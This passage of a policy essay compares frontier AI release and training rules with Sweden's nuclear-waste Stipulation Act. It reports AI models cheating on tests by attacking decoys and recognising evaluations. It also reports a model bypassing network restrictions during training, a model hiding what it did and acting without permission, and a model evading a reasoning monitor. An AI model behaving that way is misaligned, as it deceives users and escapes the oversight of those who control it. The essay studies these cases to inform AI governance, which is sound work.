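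A model reaches that threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra could do either. At this stage, uncertainty was enough to restrict work on the model. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access, and let other work continue.

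A second announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), followed on 18 August. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also extended its automatic monitoring. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity it covered. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

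On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The evidence that Astra was Critical was strong. It got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

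The evidence for the safeguards was weaker. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Because Astra did not refuse every request, OpenAI also relied on separate detectors and closer checks of suspicious accounts.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would misbehave on their own initiative. It gave them very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with decoy targets they could attack to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging only if it did not recognise the tests, because a model may behave well when it detects that it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes Astra as highly aware of when it was under evaluation, sometimes without showing it. A safety case would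 have had to deal with that objection, whereas the framework required only that OpenAI's leaders be satisfied that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get it within days. The lasting restriction was on the most advanced hacking abilities, which OpenAI initially gave only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would also delay some legitimate work to find and fix security flaws.

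### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a model in training bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Bloomberg wrote in mid-November that training had only recently resumed, so some training may have stopped for longer than 11 days.

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, at the end of September. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the explanation that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Jain, the new model was worse than its predecessor because it was not always honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's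 chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business.

Altman's description may be accurate, since customers don't want a dishonest assistant either. The stated reasons concerned the model's behaviour, whereas the thresholds measure what a model can do. A company could therefore satisfy every threshold rule and still have a good reason to hold a model back, and OpenAI deserves credit for holding the model back.

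An outsider cannot tell from the accounts cited here why OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra but not GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 6.2 on 17 November. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi, the new model matched GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading a monitor of its reasoning in some tests. It was also OpenAI's first release at the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

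The Critical threshold had meanwhile become less of an obstacle. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also met it, to paying and educational users. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the model kept the protections built for Astra and cost half as much as its predecessor. Reusing protections is sensible if they work, but each reuse depends on OpenAI's judgement in September.

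### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new kinds of complexity appear at each level of capability.

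The documents would cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new security flaw undermines the argument, the company must be ready to pause all the runs that depend on that argument.

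The dissenting report is probably the most useful of these rules, because it assigns someone to find fault. The single veto also prevents a majority from outvoting a reviewer with serious doubts. Still, all the reviewers work for OpenAI, so the veto works only if they are willing to delay a product their employer wants. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into effect internally. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they also did not cover release at all.

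*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments for deploying a system. A safety case for training has the added difficulty that the system does not yet exist. The developer can only test earlier versions and the environment meant to contain the new one, then argue that the results will carry over. The escape of 20 September came from a gap in that containment, which OpenAI had already spent weeks strengthening.

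By 18 November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review to move from research to employee use and another before public release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the containment. The post is less definite about who decides, stating that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's judgements.

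OpenAI went further on 30 November and asked for common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests.

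The proposal's obvious weakness is measurement. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. The proposal also left open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI argued that common standards would let a company be cautious without losing ground to rivals. That would solve the problem that led Anthropic to narrow its pledge, but only if somebody can enforce the standards.

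### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which sets out these duties in more detail, commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also commit to sending the EU's AI Office a report explaining that judgement, normally before release. The report resembles a safety case, but the developer does not need the Office's approval. The European Commission can later fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model.

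The EU's AI Act is stricter about certain uses of AI. For example, the maker of a system for sorting job applicants must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, although makers usually do this assessment themselves. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

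California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They can change the framework but must publish their reasons. The state can seek up to a million dollars for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework, though this is a small penalty for companies of this size.

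It is less clear which promises the state can enforce. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the Californian and European laws. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. If only the separate document counts as the legal framework, the state may be unable to enforce some of the company's strictest rules, perhaps including the duty to stop work on a Critical model.

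New York came closest to setting a condition on release. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Even under the original bill, developers would have judged the risk themselves before release, and the state could have sued afterwards.

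None of these laws requires a developer to prove to an outside authority that a general-purpose model is safe before releasing it. They require developers to have a process and disclose it, but let them decide whether to release the model. GovAI notes that all three laws built on the companies' voluntary frameworks, which helps to explain this approach.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight releases, in which the developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, work differently. Most of Astra's safeguards run on OpenAI's own computers, so the company can detect an attack, restrict an account or stop a task halfway. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out such safeguards and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

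A developer therefore has to argue that the model would be safe even without its safeguards, usually because it is not capable enough to do severe harm. OpenAI took this approach before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still fell short of OpenAI's High threshold. This is a better test than checking whether the model refuses harmful requests, but somebody may later find a more effective way to retrain it. A model with Astra's hacking ability could hardly pass such a test.

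The laws make few exceptions for open weights. The EU exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk, and California's definition of release includes letting others copy and modify a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* likewise treats publishing the weights as one kind of release. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI argues that international standards should cover open and closed models alike. But all these laws depend on enforcement after release, which is much weaker for open-weight models. If the European Commission ordered a developer to withdraw one, the developer could delete its own copy but could not recall those that other people had already downloaded.

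## How far the Swedish case carries over to AI releases

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, usually weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal mainly with the early atomic age, rivalry between states, and international bodies and treaties. A newer group looks at domestic safety rules, including those for nuclear power. Hatz mentions no study of waste disposal, so the comparison with the Stipulation Act below is original, except for points credited to named works. It therefore has no published criticism to draw on.

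Hatz argues that such comparisons are useful even when the technologies differ, because we also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that nuclear frameworks inflate expectations and distract from practical rules for particular sectors. That article is about non-proliferation, so its objection has less force against a domestic licensing rule. Hatz also reports a limitation that is harder to answer. History happened only once, so nobody can observe what Sweden would have done without the Act.

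### A standard that nobody could meet literally

Nobody could show that waste storage would be literally "absolutely safe", so Swedish ministers had to decide what the words meant. The plan in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), for a single project to build AI with broadly human abilities, would raise a similar problem. Technical teams would have to make a robust safety case to the project's board before passing each of a series of thresholds. But the paper accepts that watertight cases for very advanced models may not be possible before those models can be trained, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

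That conclusion assumes the board would apply the standard strictly. In Sweden, the standard led to one refusal, and about nine months later the Government approved the reactors on a looser reading. When stopping is expensive, the people in charge may reinterpret the standard rather than stop.

Hardly anyone proposes absolute safety for AI, however. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk, and other proposals refer to acceptable risk. These standards are closer to the Swedish law of 1984 than to the Act of 1977, which weakens the parallel, but "acceptable" also needs interpreting. Some researchers in Hatz's review would settle its meaning in advance through "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear regulation that requires developers to show that they keep certain risks below fixed levels.

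A fixed level could have worked in Sweden, because KBS could calculate a radiation dose and compare it with the international limit. AI developers have no accepted way to calculate the chance that a model will help somebody cause a catastrophe, so a numerical limit might only shift the argument to how to estimate that chance. But a vague standard leaves a regulator open to pressure, because it's hard to prove that a lenient reading is wrong. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts missing definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps in British AI rules.

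### Testing a finished product

The Act applied to reactors that were already finished or under construction, so a refusal was expensive for the owner and potentially for the state. A test before an AI release also comes after the company has spent most of the money. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on this stage. They argue that the claim of safety in these cases tends to rest on the developer having found nothing wrong with the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the argument for its safety.

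A late test is less wasteful for AI than it was for reactors, because a developer can retrain a model that fails. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 about seven weeks later. The commercial pressure may be greater for AI, though. A nine-month refusal would take up about 2 per cent of the life of a reactor that runs for 40 years. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so the same delay could use up most of a model's commercial life.

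An earlier test would reduce that pressure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do, and eventually wait for approval. Refusing a run early wastes little, but there is less evidence to judge it on because the model does not exist yet. Sweden's 2026 law on new reactors, which also applies before construction, involves the same tradeoff.

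### Evidence from the applicant

KBS belonged to the companies that wanted to start the reactors, and it had hired so many of Sweden's experts that independent ones were hard to find. AI developers also design and run most of the tests on their own models. This is not a defect in itself, because applicants usually know their systems best, and nuclear power and aviation also rely on applicants' evidence.

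The Swedish arrangement was tolerable because KBS published its assumptions, so Johansson and Steen could recalculate the doses with different ones and ministers could read both versions. Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's tests of Astra without access to the model and to versions with some safeguards removed. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gets such access through voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the company and government testers disagree about safety.

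Some American states are moving towards outside checks. Tam's *United States*, a November 2026 survey of the rules, reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. The audits will check whether a company complies with its duties, not recalculate the risk of a particular release.

Open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to examine. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) opposes open-weight release of the most capable models but counts independent auditing and reproducible research among the benefits of open weights. However, an audit of downloaded weights comes too late to prevent their release, so the critics would need access beforehand, as the reviewers of KBS-1 had.

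### Politicians as judges

In Sweden, ministers took the final decision, after advice from a board of mostly politicians. The online explainer *Safety cases explained* points out that an AI company can usually release a model whatever its tests show. The Commons committee thinks that a government accountable to Parliament should ultimately decide which risks society accepts. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed licensing the most advanced systems and requiring the developer to prove that a system is suitable for release.

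The Swedish case is a weak argument for leaving safety decisions to politicians. Fälldin had made up his mind before the Inspectorate reported, and the three party leaders settled a geological question by negotiation. But Johansson and Steen were right that deciding how much evidence is enough involves values as well as science. AI company leaders have to make the same kind of judgement about releases, but they have a financial interest in the answer and voters cannot remove them.

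A better objection is that Sweden mixed a political question with a factual one. Geologists could judge whether the drilling at Sternö had found a large enough block of good rock, while ministers had to decide how much doubt to accept. The board confused the two questions when it answered doubts about the rock by saying the rock was not very important. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would separate them more clearly. Government laboratories and agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, as they do for nuclear facilities, and examiners stationed inside the companies would check the safeguards. Politics could still affect where the agencies set the levels, but a reader could tell whether a dispute was about the facts or about the limits.

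The default when nobody decides also matters. Swedish ministers could keep a reactor empty by withholding permission. Anthropic has proposed nearly the opposite to members of the US Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge to block the model.

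In October 1978 nobody knew whether Sweden had measured enough good rock. Under a rule like the one in Anthropic's draft, the Government would have had to prove there was a danger, and the two reactors might well have started that autumn. Anthropic's defence, reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, is that the bill would give the federal government power to block or deter dangerous releases. That would add to current federal safeguards, which are largely voluntary. The rule would also avoid delaying the many releases that are probably harmless. But it would work badly when evidence of danger is slow to appear, which is when requiring a demonstration of safety beforehand is most useful.

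### Proof of a method and proof about one model

In 1978 the Government asked for evidence about a particular body of rock, but the 1984 law required only a method. For AI, the method would be a set of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its users, and the equivalent of the rock is a particular model used by particular people. OpenAI relied partly on the method when it reused Astra's protections for GPT-6.1 Terra.

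Proof that a method works in one setting is weaker evidence in another. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case covers one system in one context, and they oppose a suggestion to turn successful arguments into fixed standards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, similarly treats a capability threshold as an incomplete rule. Two equally capable models may need different treatment if attackers can already get a substitute for one, or if defenders have more time to prepare for the other.

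Rock is admittedly a poor analogy for an AI model. KBS had only five boreholes at Sternö, and if the rock was bad it had to look for another site. An AI developer can test a model with millions of questions and retrain it if the answers are bad. It should therefore be easier to prove that a particular model is safe than it was to prove that a particular site was safe for waste.

Developers can certainly collect more data on an AI model than geologists can on the rock at a disposal site, but the data may be less trustworthy. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas drilling a hole does not make the surrounding rock look sounder than it is. Running more tests does not help if the model recognises all of them.

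### Activities outside the test

The Stipulation Act left out the five reactors already running and required very little of Barsebäck 2. AI rules have similar gaps. The framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend more than a billion on AI research. The Commons committee points out that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, a 2023 article, objects to exempting today's systems while preparing for more dangerous ones. It argues that harms compound, so governments must also regulate current models if later ones are built on them.

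Sweden's exemptions did limited damage because each exempt reactor added a roughly predictable amount of spent fuel, and one repository can hold all of it. An exemption for AI could defeat the purpose of the test, because an attacker needs only one capable model. In OpenAI's 2025 assessment, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

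A developer can therefore argue that one more release adds little risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this added risk the marginal risk, and warns that small increases can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable. Sweden's spent fuel would have added up in the same way. By 1990 the first six reactors would have produced 1,400 tonnes, and the seven planned after them would have added fewer than 200 tonnes each on average. Each owner could truthfully have called its own share small, although together the seven reactors would have nearly doubled the total.

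### Approval while research continues

The Swedish approvals of 1979 and 1984 required the companies to keep studying the problem they were supposed to have solved. The history of waste research supports this requirement, though it was logically awkward. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Final thoughts* (2025) reports clear progress since the late 1980s in understanding how spent fuel and glass behave underground. International guidance on safety cases for repositories also changed when OECD/NEA (2013) replaced a 2004 description to take account of experience. Andersson (2020) adds that organisations building repositories need to keep their expertise in long-term safety after they get a licence.

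Feakins and colleagues make the same demand of AI developers. They argue that a safety case should run from the start of development until the system is retired, and that one written only to get approval becomes a bureaucratic formality, or "paper safety". OpenAI likewise describes its training guidelines as early and expects them to change.

A promise of further research makes it easier to approve something too soon. Sweden lost its main means of pressure once the reactors had fuel. A government could have more influence over an AI model that runs on its developer's own computers, because it could order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model after release. But it would have to act before too many businesses relied on the model, much as Swedes came to rely on the reactors.

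### What the Act produced

Despite these weaknesses, *Model or Muddle?*, which is generally critical of Swedish waste policy, says the Act forced the industry to move quickly and launch KBS. Within about a year and a half, the project had produced designs for both disposal routes. The Government sought reviews at home and abroad, and critics could quote the project's own background reports against it. No current law requires an AI developer to go through a comparable public review before releasing a model.

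Some of this work would probably have happened anyway. The Aka Committee had already asked for drilling, but it saw less urgency and planned mainly to follow other countries on direct disposal. The Act probably brought the Swedish work forward by several years, especially on direct disposal, which Sweden eventually chose.

The same documents also helped the industry to defend reactors. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* describes similarly mixed motives in President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for an international atomic agency, which was partly an attempt to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks. Safety measures can serve AI companies in this way too. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies' leaders cited their own voluntary pauses when they called for tighter rules on 30 November. The leaders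 may be sincere, and the pauses may have been wise. But a published safety case would also be good publicity, so it would need readers who are looking for mistakes.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Sweden could correct its mistakes because the spent fuel stayed in pools. An AI developer that hosts its own model can also do this to some extent, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that developers lose control over every downloaded copy.

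According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model's safety training is the only developer safeguard that still applies after an open-weight release. Safety then depends largely on whether the effects of that training last when somebody trains the model further, and often they don't. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed.

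Hatz reports that researchers comparing controls on computer chips and uranium found no direct nuclear parallel for the release of model weights. The nearest Swedish equivalent would have been a rule requiring the companies to bury all the waste irretrievably on the day a reactor started. KBS-1 would not have met such a rule, since the companies later replaced its canister and abandoned its site. A developer releasing open weights therefore needs stronger proof than the Swedish Government accepted in 1979. The open-weight framework comes closer to that standard by allowing full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and versions maliciously altered by others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes that demonstrated safety should determine how openly a developer releases a model.

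Caution about open weights also has drawbacks. People can run open models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and avoid depending on a few large companies. Withholding a model may achieve little if a rival releases an equivalent one a month later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats it as unresolved whether present access controls even stop the people who cause most concern. These are reasons to examine each release on its merits, but they don't make a mistaken release easier to reverse.

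The two cases also differ in how fast conditions change. KBS could reasonably assume that rock 500 metres down would change little over thousands of years. Users find new purposes for an AI model within days, and attackers, unlike groundwater, deliberately look for whatever the safety case left out. Safety engineers have mostly dealt with accidents, and Feakins and colleagues note that safety arguments and security arguments have historically been separate fields. Because uses and attacks change so quickly, a safety case for AI may go out of date in months, and an approval based on it would need an early expiry date. The Swedish fuelling permits also had time limits, but those ran for years.

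One advantage of fast change is that mistakes come to light sooner. This feedback is useful as long as the first failure is not a catastrophe. OpenAI learned of a gap in its containment from the escape of September 2026, whereas nobody alive will find out whether a copper canister lasts 100,000 years.

Finally, the Act required proof about the burial of waste decades later, not about the reactor itself. A wrong decision in 1979 put nobody in immediate danger, which probably made a weak case easier to accept. A safety case for an AI release covers a system that people are about to use, and a mistake could hurt them the same week. The people who approve the release therefore have more reason to be strict. They also have better evidence, because they can test the actual system instead of predicting how an unbuilt repository will perform.

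Conditions on training are closer to the Swedish Act, because the developer has to argue about a model that does not exist yet, just as KBS had to argue about a repository that existed only on paper. The waste companies met the Act's condition with a plan, supported by calculations and some hurried fieldwork, and the Government accepted it. A government that wanted more than a plan from AI developers would have to specify in advance which experiments they must finish before training begins.
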